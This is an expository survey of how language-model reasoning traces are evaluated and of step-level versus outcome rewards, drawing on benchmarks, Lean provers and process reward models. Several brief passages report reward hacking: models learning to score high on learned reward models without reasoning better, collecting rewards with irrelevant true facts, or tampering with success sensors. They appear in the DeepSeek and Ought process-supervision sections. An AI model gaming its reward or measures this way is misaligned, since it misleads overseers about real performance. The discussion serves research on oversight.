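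Comparing a model's formula with a hidden one can lead a judge to reject a correct answer, because a proof can sometimes work equally well with a different formula. In one example, the model must supply a pair of matrices to represent a certain class. DeepSeek-V3.2's pair differed from the original in a few signs and was wrong because it belonged to a different polynomial. But many other pairs correctly represent the class, and a judge that checks only for equivalence with the hidden pair could reject one of them.

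The scores are also better for comparing models than for measuring how good each one is. When seven models had to restore formulas hidden in olympiad proofs, they ranked in much the same order as when experts graded their complete proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.79, but their scores were far higher. OpenAI's o3 restored 52.9% of the formulas but earned only 20.5% of the experts' points.

A different way to help the judge is to give it a short list of the claims that any correct solution needs. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, wrote such lists, with 2 to 10 entries, for the 150 problems of their ReasoningMath-Plus benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro uses the list to judge each step of a solution, and a fixed formula turns its verdicts into a score out of 10:

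```text
score                =  10 × (valid steps / all steps) − length penalty − early-error penalty
early-error penalty  =  5 × (1 − H(t − 1) / H_max)
```

Here t is the position of the first error. H(t) is the sum, over the first t steps, of the risk that a solution with no errors so far goes wrong at that step, as measured on the 14 models in the study. H_max is the maximum of H(t). The penalty is larger when the first error comes earlier, on the assumption that an early error spoils more of what follows. For example, a five-step solution of the expected length with one wrong step starts with 8 points. If the wrong step is the first, H(0) is 0 and the penalty is the full 5 points, which leaves 3. A first error after step 25 incurs no penalty. The score cannot fall below zero.

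The length penalty is harder to defend. Under the published formula, a solution about 47% longer than the reference already loses the maximum of 3 points. If the reference has five steps and a model writes eight correct ones, the model can score at most 7 out of 10. This is at odds with the researchers' statement that the lists do not prescribe how a model should write its reasoning. It also makes the score depend on where the solution is split into steps.

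The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human graders' scores, which is useful for comparing averages but weak for grading a single solution. Adding the two penalties to the judge's step verdicts raised the correlation only from 0.637 to 0.642. The human graders also deducted points for early errors, but at most 1 out of 10, so their grading gives little support for a penalty of up to 5 points.

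More surprisingly, the list of necessary claims seems to have made the judge worse. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human graders and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.436 with the list and 0.608 with only the problem and the final answer. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues suggest that without the list, the judge was more willing to accept valid solutions that took a different route. Judges also had trouble with altered equations, which fits this explanation. But the human graders awarded up to 7 points for covering the claims on the list, so they should have marked down unusual routes too. They also awarded 3 points for the right answer, which may have favoured a judge that knew the answer.

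## Correct answers reached through invalid steps

Human labels and model judges can be wrong, so they can only provide an estimate of how often a correct answer comes with a wrong step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* counts these cases exactly by using computer-generated word problems, for which the necessary steps are known. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace was 0.5% on the longest problems in the model's training range and 31.6% on the hardest problems outside it.

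### Checking a trace against its problem

The problems come from a generator called iGSM. In one of them, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The reference trace has five steps:

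1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which becomes 16
5. Organs in the marsh: z = A × m = 336, which becomes 14

The generator stores which other quantities each quantity depends on. A checking program then tests whether a trace defines each name before using it, uses the right quantities in each definition, gets the arithmetic right, and ends with the quantity in the question. A valid trace passes all four tests. The program checks the answer separately.

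The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on problems that need up to 15 operations, always with valid traces, and tested it on 4,096 problems at each of five lengths:

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 32% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 33% |
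| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 34% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 32% |

The last column, calculated from the study's counts, helps explain the rise. Beyond the training range, about a third of invalid traces end in the right answer at every length. On longer problems, the model made more errors and produced fewer valid solutions, but its errors were no more likely to be harmless.

Doubling the training barely changed the result, and 29% of correct answers at 23 operations still had invalid traces. But the model was weaker than those iGSM's creators trained with the same recipe. They reported a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of the 23-operation problems, compared with 39.7% here. A better model might reach the same failure rate only on longer problems.

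### How an error can leave the answer unchanged

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 366 of these, the fault is visible in the trace itself, usually because the program could not parse it. The other 384 look like ordinary solutions with correct arithmetic, and the error appears only on comparison with the problem. In nearly all of them, a step uses the wrong quantity:

| Why the answer was still correct | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
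|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong quantity gave the right value | 14 | 130 | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 4 | 61 | 119 |
| The wrong value reached the answer but made no difference | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 0 | 1 | 4 |

In one problem from the third row, a quantity is 5 more than X, and the answer is 9 times the difference between that quantity and X. The model calculated X as 15 instead of 6, but the difference is 5 whatever X is. In a problem from the last row, the model gave a quantity the value 17 instead of 0 and never used it again.

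Modular arithmetic makes it more likely that an invalid step will still lead to the correct answer. There are only 23 possible values, so two quantities often coincide, and about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. Errors in ordinary mathematics can also leave the answer correct, as in the 16/64 example, but there is no reason to expect this to happen at the same rate.

The check also fails some steps that a teacher would accept. In the manatee problem, a model fails if it writes m = A + w instead of m = Q + w, although the problem states that A and Q are equal. The first row of the table may include such legitimate substitutions, and the study doesn't count them separately. The other three rows contain 143 cases at 23 operations in which the model definitely calculated a wrong value. That is 6% of the correct answers, a safer minimum for real mistakes than 31.6%.

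The check doesn't test how a step combines its quantities, so a trace can pass even if it multiplies the wrong pairs of numbers. At 23 operations, 109 traces passed the check but ended in a wrong answer.

### Does the trace produce the answer?

A valid trace followed by a correct answer might suggest that the model used the steps to find the answer. To test this, researchers trained other models on the same kinds of problems but changed the traces. Some models learned from traces from other problems, and one learned to answer with no trace at all. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the words and symbols at the start of each trace and left the rest intact. The 30% version shuffled about 29% of the text.

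| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces correctly answered 82% of the problems in its training range, although every trace it wrote was about a different problem. The model with no trace did better. Most problems in that range are short, and both models solved nearly all problems with up to four operations. On long problems, both scored little better than a program that always answers 0.

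Training on correct traces helps, but mainly on long problems. On a four-operation problem, the model trained on correct traces writes a valid solution and gets the right answer, but so does a model that answers without writing any steps, so the valid solution is weak evidence that the first model needed its steps.

A trace can help without being valid. The model with scrambled traces solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model with no trace, even though none of its traces passed the check. The scrambled part still contains the names and values from the original steps, and the model may use them when it writes later sentences. This fits the view in *State over Tokens* (2025) that a trace stores the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that its meaning in English may be a poor guide to what it does.

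Another experiment looked at apparent planning. The model trained on correct traces almost never calculates a quantity it doesn't need, which iGSM's creators took as a sign that it works out in advance what the question requires. But its training traces never included unnecessary steps either. When the researchers trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the first model.

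The training questions also always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers changed the question to a different quantity, the original model sometimes calculated parts of the chain that only the old question needed. This happened in 3.7% of its correct solutions to 20-operation problems, up from 0.4%, and in 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. The model had partly learned to work toward the last quantity, but it usually adjusted to the new question, since more than 90% of its correct solutions had no unnecessary steps.

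Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari found in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) that the form of a trace affects how closely its steps and answer are linked. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version of the traces gave each operation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", followed by the resulting equation. Another gave only the operations.

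| | Equation after every step | Operations only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 97.3% | 58.7% |
| Correct answers with wrong steps | 0% | 16.6% |
| The same, with random operations inserted | at most 3% | up to 35% |

A model trained to answer without steps scored 56.4%, so naming the operations added almost nothing. The version that wrote out equations relied on them. When Nadgir and colleagues replaced its current equation with one from another problem, it tended to solve the new equation. This is much stronger evidence that a trace produces the answer than a valid trace alone, because changing the trace changed the answer. The same reliance made the model fragile. When the researchers inserted random operations into its solutions, it got fewer right answers than the version that only named operations.

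### Mazes and search logs

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, report an even weaker connection between traces and answers. They trained models to write a log of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a path through a maze. Each entry records that the search has discovered a cell or finished with it. A program replays the log and rejects it if, for example, the search enters a wall or finishes with a cell it had not discovered. The path itself counts as correct if it is legal and reaches the goal.

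On mazes of the difficulty used in training, 87.9% of the correct paths had a valid log. On the mazes that needed the longest searches, 51.8% of the correct paths had one, and the share of mazes solved fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

This test is harsh because a single mistake invalidates the whole log. The longest searches take more than 4,000 tokens, or roughly 850 entries. One mistake per 1,200 entries would invalidate half the logs of that length, so many invalid logs may be almost entirely correct.

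The training comparison is harder to dismiss. A model trained on logs from unrelated mazes solved 83.3% of test mazes, slightly more than the 79.9% solved by a model trained on the correct logs. A model trained without logs solved 10.0%. On a different kind of maze, the model trained on unrelated logs solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on the correct logs.

In the word problems, by contrast, unrelated traces were slightly worse than none. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which shares two authors with the maze study, suggests a reason for the difference on unfamiliar problems. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas the harder word problems required a longer sequence of calculations, which the model may have to write down. This doesn't explain why unrelated traces were so much better than none in the mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues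 speculate that the extra text acts as a kind of prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, regardless of what it means to a reader.

The researchers also continued training with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. One model's success rate on its own type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For another model, both figures rose, so answers can improve without traces becoming less valid.

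Valmeekam and colleagues claim that traces can help without meaning what they appear to mean, not that traces are always meaningless. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group, argues against treating traces as thoughts. It also discusses researchers who disagree, including some who see shifting perspectives in the traces and credit those shifts for the models' success. The maze results cannot settle that dispute for large models, which learn from human writing rather than search logs.

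### Reasoning from documents

Outside mathematics and puzzles, a program usually cannot check every step. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied questions that models had to answer from supplied passages, and called a step unfaithful if the passages did not support it. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer.

That figure is better compared with the share of invalid traces that end in a correct answer, which was about a third for the word problems. It should not be compared with the 31.6% for word problems, which is the share of correct answers that have invalid traces.

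"Unfaithful" covers more than mistakes. A model that answers from its own knowledge may write a true step that the passages don't support, and such a step can easily lead to a correct answer. About half of the traces for the test questions come from multiple-choice logic exams, where a model can also guess correctly.

People labelled the 437 traces in the test set, and the pairs of annotators agreed well. But Pham and colleagues chose traces on which three language models had disagreed. Obvious errors are probably rare in such a sample, and they may be the errors most likely to lead to a wrong answer, so the share for ordinary traces could be lower than 49.5%. Language models alone labelled the much larger training set.

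Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, looked at a system that searches Wikipedia several times before answering. They examined 500 runs on each of three question sets:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.2% | 38.8% | 11.2% |
| Correct answers reached without an error | 80.4% | 44.9% | 56.3% |
| Correct answers with a claim based on no evidence | 11.3% | 21.6% | 31.0% |
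| Correct answers with a claim based on an irrelevant document | 4.3% | 29.9% | 9.1% |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, more than half of the correct answers involved an error. The MuSiQue percentages are based on only about 56 correct answers. Some of the unsupported claims may well be true, but people who use a search system to get sourced answers would still want to know that those claims are unsupported.

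People made the final judgements here too, but a language model's suggestions guided them, so they may have overlooked errors that the model missed. Language models miss many such errors. When Jeon and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to find the faulty runs, it caught only 56% to 62% of them, depending on the question set.

### When skipping a step is not an error

A generated problem comes with one known correct chain of steps, but there may be others. An evaluator who treats every departure from the known chain as a mistake will mark any other valid chain as invalid.

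Saparov and He (2022) encountered this problem in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, one of the first step-level evaluations. Their dataset, PrOntoQA, generates small logic problems, often with invented words so that models can't rely on what they already know. A program translates each sentence of a model's answer back into logic. Given that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores and that carnivores are mammals, a model might directly conclude "Fae is a mammal". This skips the step "Fae is a carnivore", but the conclusion still follows from the premises.

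Saparov and He therefore scored proofs in several ways. The strictest score accepted only single steps from the known proof, while the most lenient also accepted skipped steps and other valid rules. Across 48 experiments with versions of GPT-3, the share of correct answers matched the lenient score fairly well and the strict score poorly. They concluded that the lenient score measures reasoning better. That conclusion assumes that correct answers reflect good reasoning, which is the question at issue, but the results show that strict scoring can greatly exaggerate the gap between correct answers and valid proofs.

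*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) represents each solution to an arithmetic problem or puzzle as a graph in which every intermediate value is known. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, and 7 × 4 = 28. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get the final 3 of 343 without computing most of the graph. Dziri and colleagues found that models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era picked up such patterns, which explains why their wrong answers were often partly right.

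In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) measure how much of a known proof a solver needs. Generators usually "plant" a proof by choosing a chain of steps and giving the solver the facts that chain starts from. Suppose a is true, a implies b, and b implies c. The planted proof might derive b and then c, but a solver could first combine the two implications into "a implies c" and then apply that to a. Both proofs have two steps, but they share none. With five implications in a row, there are 42 shortest proofs, and no step appears in all of them.

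Juran and colleagues call a step mandatory if every possible proof contains it, and they define the required depth of a problem as its number of mandatory steps. This depth depends on which rules the solver may use. If the solver can't combine implications, all five steps of the long chain are mandatory. Adding rules can make a step avoidable but never mandatory. A problem with a required depth of zero can still be hard, since it could have two ten-step proofs with no steps in common.

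Existing datasets vary widely in how many mandatory steps their problems have. Problems labelled as five steps deep have 4.7 mandatory steps on average in ProofWriter but only 2.1 in FLD×2, another collection of logic problems. In ZebraLogic, which consists of grid puzzles, 71% of the individual answers examined have no mandatory step.

A shortcut can also keep a whole task from testing the reasoning it was designed to test. In one dataset, a model reads about objects being moved between boxes and must state what a box contains at the end. In the basic version, the last sentence that mentions an object always gives its final location, so the model can answer correctly without tracking the moves.

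To see whether required depth makes problems harder for models, Juran and colleagues generated logic problems in which every planted step is mandatory. The model had to say whether a statement follows from the given facts, contradicts them, or is undecided. The table shows accuracy on problems of the first two kinds:

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
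| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy fell steeply for gpt-oss-120b, only slightly for Gemma and not at all for DeepSeek. The drop for gpt-oss-120b also appears among problems with similar numbers of facts, so problem length does not fully explain it. The model typically erred by answering "undecided" and reporting that a fact was missing. In every such case that the researchers traced by hand, the fact was in the problem.

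Required depth is a good way to set a test's difficulty, but it doesn't justify marking a model down for every mandatory step missing from its trace. A model may carry out a step without writing it down, as people often do. To find actual errors, an evaluator should check whether each claim follows from the problem and the earlier claims, not whether it matches the planted proof.

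## Step scores as a training signal

If step scores show where reasoning goes wrong, they might also help train models to reason better. A model rewarded only for correct final answers gets full credit for an invalid trace that happens to reach the right answer, and when its answer is wrong, the reward doesn't show where the mistake was. Experiments suggest that step feedback can make reasoning more accurate, but its effect on how many problems a model solves is less consistent.

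### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process feedback using a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome feedback, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and then trained on those with the right answer. For process feedback, it trained on complete solutions written by people.

They also trained reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each test problem. The outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. The process reward model learned from human step labels on 1,560 solutions.

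| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

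Training on full solutions barely improved the answers but greatly reduced the reasoning errors. In one problem, a man uses 6 face masks a day and the question is how many he uses in 2 days. A model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and correctly answered 12. The error rates in the last column are rough, because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators marked it, and 31.7% if it counted when either did.

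The outcome reward model also reduced reasoning errors, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer. They expect training on outcomes alone to work less well outside mathematics, where bad steps may more often lead to a good result.

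Training a good step checker doesn't always require step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check steps, using 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. The model scored 77.7 on ProcessBench, and a version built on a reasoning model scored 85.2, not far below o1-mini.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer benefit for final answers, using a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (MATH) and far more feedback (800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions). Its process reward model scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was right. Choosing among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, the model picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 recent exam questions, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared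 with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled test with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and gave every small model the same solutions. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Labels for whether the whole solution was sound came second, and labels from checking the final answer came last. So part of the benefit of step labels came from not rewarding answers that were right by luck, and part came from showing where the first error was.

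Lightman and colleagues used the step feedback only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their results therefore don't show that step feedback makes a model reason better.

### Rewarding each tactic in Lean

Kim and Yun did train the model that writes the solutions, and they used Lean in place of human labellers. The model writes four proofs of each theorem. In ordinary outcome-only training, it becomes more likely to write proofs like those that beat the average of the four, and less likely to write the others. Kim and Yun add a reward r for each tactic:

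```text
r  =   1      if Lean accepts the whole proof
r  =  −0.05   if the proof fails and the tactic comes before the first error
r  =  −0.10   if the proof fails and the tactic is the first error or comes later

signal  =  (g − mean) / sd  +  (r − mean)
```

Here g is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a failed one, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) of g are taken over the four proofs. Every token of the proof gets the first part of the signal, but only the first token of each tactic gets the second part, because it usually names the tactic and so largely determines what the step does. Tactics after the first error count as failed because they continue a broken proof.

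Suppose one of four attempts at the running example succeeds, and one of the failures is:

```lean
theorem two_ab_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  rw [← sub_nonneg]
  have h := sq_nonneg (a + b)
  exact h
```

The first line is the same useful opening as in the reference proof. The second states a true fact about the wrong square, (a + b)² instead of (a − b)². The third offers that fact as a proof of the goal, and Lean rejects it. The mean of g is 0.25 and its sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the signals are:

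| Line | Lean's verdict | Outcome part | Step part | Signal on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted | −0.50 | −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 | −0.80 |
| 2 | Accepted | −0.50 | −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 | −0.80 |
| 3 | Rejected | −0.50 | −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35 | −0.85 |

A negative signal makes the model less likely to write the same thing again. The useful first line gets nearly the same penalty as the error and exactly the same as the useless second line. In the successful proof, the first token of every tactic gets a signal of 1.50 + 0.75 = 2.25.

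Step rewards could matter most when all four attempts to prove a theorem fail. The outcome scores are then identical, so outcome-only training gets no signal from that theorem. Step rewards still differ between accepted tactics (−0.05) and failed ones (−0.10).

Kim and Yun trained two provers on 10,000 theorems and compared the combined signal with outcome-only training:

| Prover and test | Attempts | Outcome only | Outcome and steps |
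|---|---|---|---|
| STP, miniF2F | 32 | 55.7% | 57.1% |
| STP, miniF2F | 64 | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP, ProofNet | 32 | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| STP, ProofNet | 64 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 32 | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 64 | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 32 | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 64 | 17.6% | 18.5% |

The combined signal was never worse, but its largest gain was 1.4 percentage points, or about three of miniF2F's 244 theorems. The pattern across rows is encouraging, but no single row is convincing because the reported standard deviations are as high as 1 point.

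In another experiment, Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same reward of −0.10, which removes all information about where the proof failed. STP still reached 57.7% and 58.7% on miniF2F with 32 and 64 attempts, about the same as the full method, so most of the benefit on miniF2F may come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, equal rewards gave only 17.6% and 18.1%, so locating the error may have helped there by about two theorems.

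### Why an accepted tactic may not help

The second line of the failed proof is valid but does not bring the proof closer to completion. Kim and Yun report a larger example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem is to find every function f from whole numbers to whole numbers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers, such as (0, 0) and (1, 2), and simplified the results. It then called a tactic for linear arithmetic, which failed.

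Lean accepted every substitution, but nine facts about particular numbers cannot determine f everywhere. A better plan is to keep b general and substitute (0, b + 1) and (1, b). This gives two expressions for f(f(b + 1)), and equating them shows that f(b + 1) − f(b) is the same for every b. Kim and Yun acknowledge that their method penalizes the final tactic as the error and misses the lack of progress before it.

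A prover would ideally know V(s), its chance of completing the proof from the current state s. Suppose that an invalid tactic ends the attempt, and that the prover's next tactic is valid with probability q. Then:

```text
V(s)  =  q × (average of V over the states that valid tactics lead to)
```

Since q is at most 1, a valid tactic raises the chance of success on average. But an individual valid tactic can lower it, even to zero, as when one leaves the false goal 2ab ≤ 0 in the running example. Kim and Yun's mathematical justification doesn't cover such dead ends, because it assumes that every accepted tactic raises the chance of success.

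Choudhary tested whether a good one-step signal helps to choose which valid tactic to follow. A fixed model proposes up to 64 tactics at each state, Lean runs them and discards the invalid ones, and a scoring method determines which of the resulting states to explore first. One scoring model learned to predict the state that follows a tactic. It picked the true next state from 17 options within the same theorem 50.18% of the time, compared with 31.55% for a model trained with a different objective.

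| How the search ranks states | Theorems proved, of 987 |
|---|---|
| The proposing model's own confidence | 308 |
| Fewest open goals, then shortest state | 304 |
| Untrained scoring model | 303.7 |
| Scoring model with 31.55% accuracy | 289.7 |
| Scoring model with 50.18% accuracy | 282.3 |

The better of the two trained models led to fewer proofs than the other, and both did worse than an untrained one. Choudhary suggests that an easily predicted state may just resemble the one before it, which would favour tactics that change little. The figures for the scoring models are averages over three training runs.

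This is strong evidence that one-step accuracy can be a poor guide to search, but only indirect evidence about step correctness. Every state in the ranking came from a valid tactic, and the score measured how predictable the state was, not how good. The experiment also used only one small scoring architecture and one proposing model, and the scoring models may have done badly because the search reached states unlike those in their training data.

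### Learning from formally checked steps

Formal tools can also supply labels for a checker that reads ordinary language. *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FoVer, a method that trains process reward models on two kinds of problem. For logic problems, the automatic solver Z3 checks whether each step follows from its stated premises. For school-level word problems, a larger language model translates each solution into an Isabelle proof. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so the researchers wrote code that checks each step on the assumption that the others are correct.

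Mistranslation does less damage here than in evaluation. The reward model trains on the translated proof, not on the original solution, so the label still fits the text it sees. Kamoi and colleagues used 40,000 labelled steps for each of two small models, half of them wrong, and tested whether the skill carried over to solutions in ordinary language:

| | Llama 3.1 8B before | After | Qwen 2.5 7B before | After |
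|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling right steps from wrong ones (ProcessBench) | 66.5 | 75.9 | 75.6 | 87.6 |
| Choosing the best of five solutions, average of 12 tests | 55.9% | 58.8% | 61.6% | 63.3% |

The first row gives the chance, in percent, that the model scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one, so guessing would give 50. Training on formal proofs also helped with prose. A reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels did better on mathematics, scoring 92.0, but it started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics.

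The improvement in choosing solutions was much smaller, and better step checking did not always lead to better choices. With Llama, training on the Isabelle labels alone raised the step-checking score to 83.5, well above the 75.9 from both kinds of label, but the share of right answers was slightly lower, at 58.0%. Kamoi and colleagues point out that one reason for such mismatches is that a good step checker will reject a solution with a right answer but a wrong step, which counts against it when only answers are scored.

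FormalML offers a simpler way to learn from steps, by training provers to prove them. Yang and colleagues took 88,174 of the step goals they had extracted from other Lean projects and had two provers each attempt every goal eight times. They then trained the provers on the proofs that Lean accepted, a method called expert iteration. One round improved single-attempt success on FormalML by about 20%. But the same tool produced both the training and test problems, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with their format. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the provers became better at complete theorems.

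### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1, its 2025 reasoning model, but gave up on them. R1 learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct final answers. DeepSeek gave three reasons in its R1 paper. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a model in training will learn to earn high scores from a learned reward model without reasoning better. Developers then have to retrain the reward model, which complicates the whole process.

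DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues' results. But it judged that the benefit did not justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

Lean largely removes the first two problems, because tactics are well-defined steps that Lean can check. The third is less serious but remains. If every accepted tactic earned a positive reward, a model could collect rewards by stating true but irrelevant facts. Kim and Yun avoid this by making all step rewards negative when the proof fails, and they report that average proof length stayed stable during training.

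### When outcome feedback is enough

Theory gives some support to DeepSeek's choice. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions, learning from outcomes does not require vastly more data than learning from step rewards. Shopping receipts give the idea. If each receipt lists the items but shows only the total, a person with enough varied receipts can still estimate prices well enough to predict the total for a new basket. In the same way, a learner can look for step rewards that add up to the observed outcomes. The error in the reward it then predicts for a new model is at most about:

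```text
H^(3/2) × √( C × log(M/δ) / N )
```

N is the number of recorded solutions, H is the number of steps in each, M is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of the new model's probability of taking a step in a given situation to that of the model that produced the data. For a fixed error, the amount of data needed grows with the cube of the number of steps, far more slowly than exponentially.

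The theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among those considered, and that what happens next depends only on the current situation and the step taken. It is also useful only if C is reasonably small. This is a problem for language models, because the "situation" is usually the entire text so far. C then compares the probabilities of whole solutions and can grow exponentially with their length. Jia and colleagues note this problem for models trained token by token. Lean's proof states may suit the theorem better, because different sequences of tactics can lead to the same state.

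Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only how much reward a model earns. If the reward is for right answers, a model that reaches them through invalid steps still earns full reward. The theorem is therefore compatible with the extra reasoning errors that Uesato and colleagues found after outcome feedback.

Jia and colleagues also prove that a good step reward can come from outcomes. The advantage of a step is the expected final reward after taking it minus the expected final reward before, under a given policy for finishing the solution. Training on advantages leads to the same best policy as training on the true rewards. A developer can estimate a step's advantage by having a model finish the solution many times from just before the step and from just after it. The advantage measures progress, which Lean's verdict does not. The useless second line in the failed proof would have an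 advantage near zero, or below zero if it made the model less likely to succeed.

The main theorem covers learning from a fixed set of recorded solutions. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that gathers data from its own attempts. They give a method that works with outcome feedback alone when coverage is good. But they also construct a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed with such feedback grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions in the reward function. With step feedback, it grows only as d². The problem is artificial, so it doesn't show how often mathematical reasoning is this hard to learn from outcomes.

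## Choosing between step scores and outcome scores

Whether step scores are worth having depends on what the evaluator can check and what the score is for. An evaluator who can check results reliably may not need to score steps. But some results take decades to appear, and a wrong result on its own rarely shows what went wrong.

### When nobody can check the result

A forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades can't be tested in time to be useful. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, Ought, 2022) argues that people can still oversee such work if they can check the reasoning behind it. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

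Their main example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A system clarifies the question and searches for studies. It then determines whether each study is relevant, whether it is a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is low enough. Finally, it combines the studies that pass. A person can check any of these judgments without knowing whether the supplements work.

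Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry that a system trained on outcomes will find ways to raise the measure without doing the job, for instance by tampering with the sensors that report success. If people judge the reasoning instead, the system has no outcome measure to game. They credit this idea mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, who later led the comparison of outcome and process feedback on word problems. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the idea is now also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

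The best reply is that steps can each look reasonable and still add up to a bad result. In the literature review, every study might pass all the checks and the conclusion could still be wrong, because journals are less likely to publish trials that find no benefit. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe how errors build up with a simple model:

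```text
error after the next step  =  J × (error so far)  +  new error
```

J is the factor by which a step multiplies the error it inherits. If a checker lets through up to 1 unit of new error per step, the total after 20 steps is at most about 9 units when J is 0.9, but can reach about 57 when J is 1.1. Cai and colleagues offer this model as an aid to analysis, not as a measured result.

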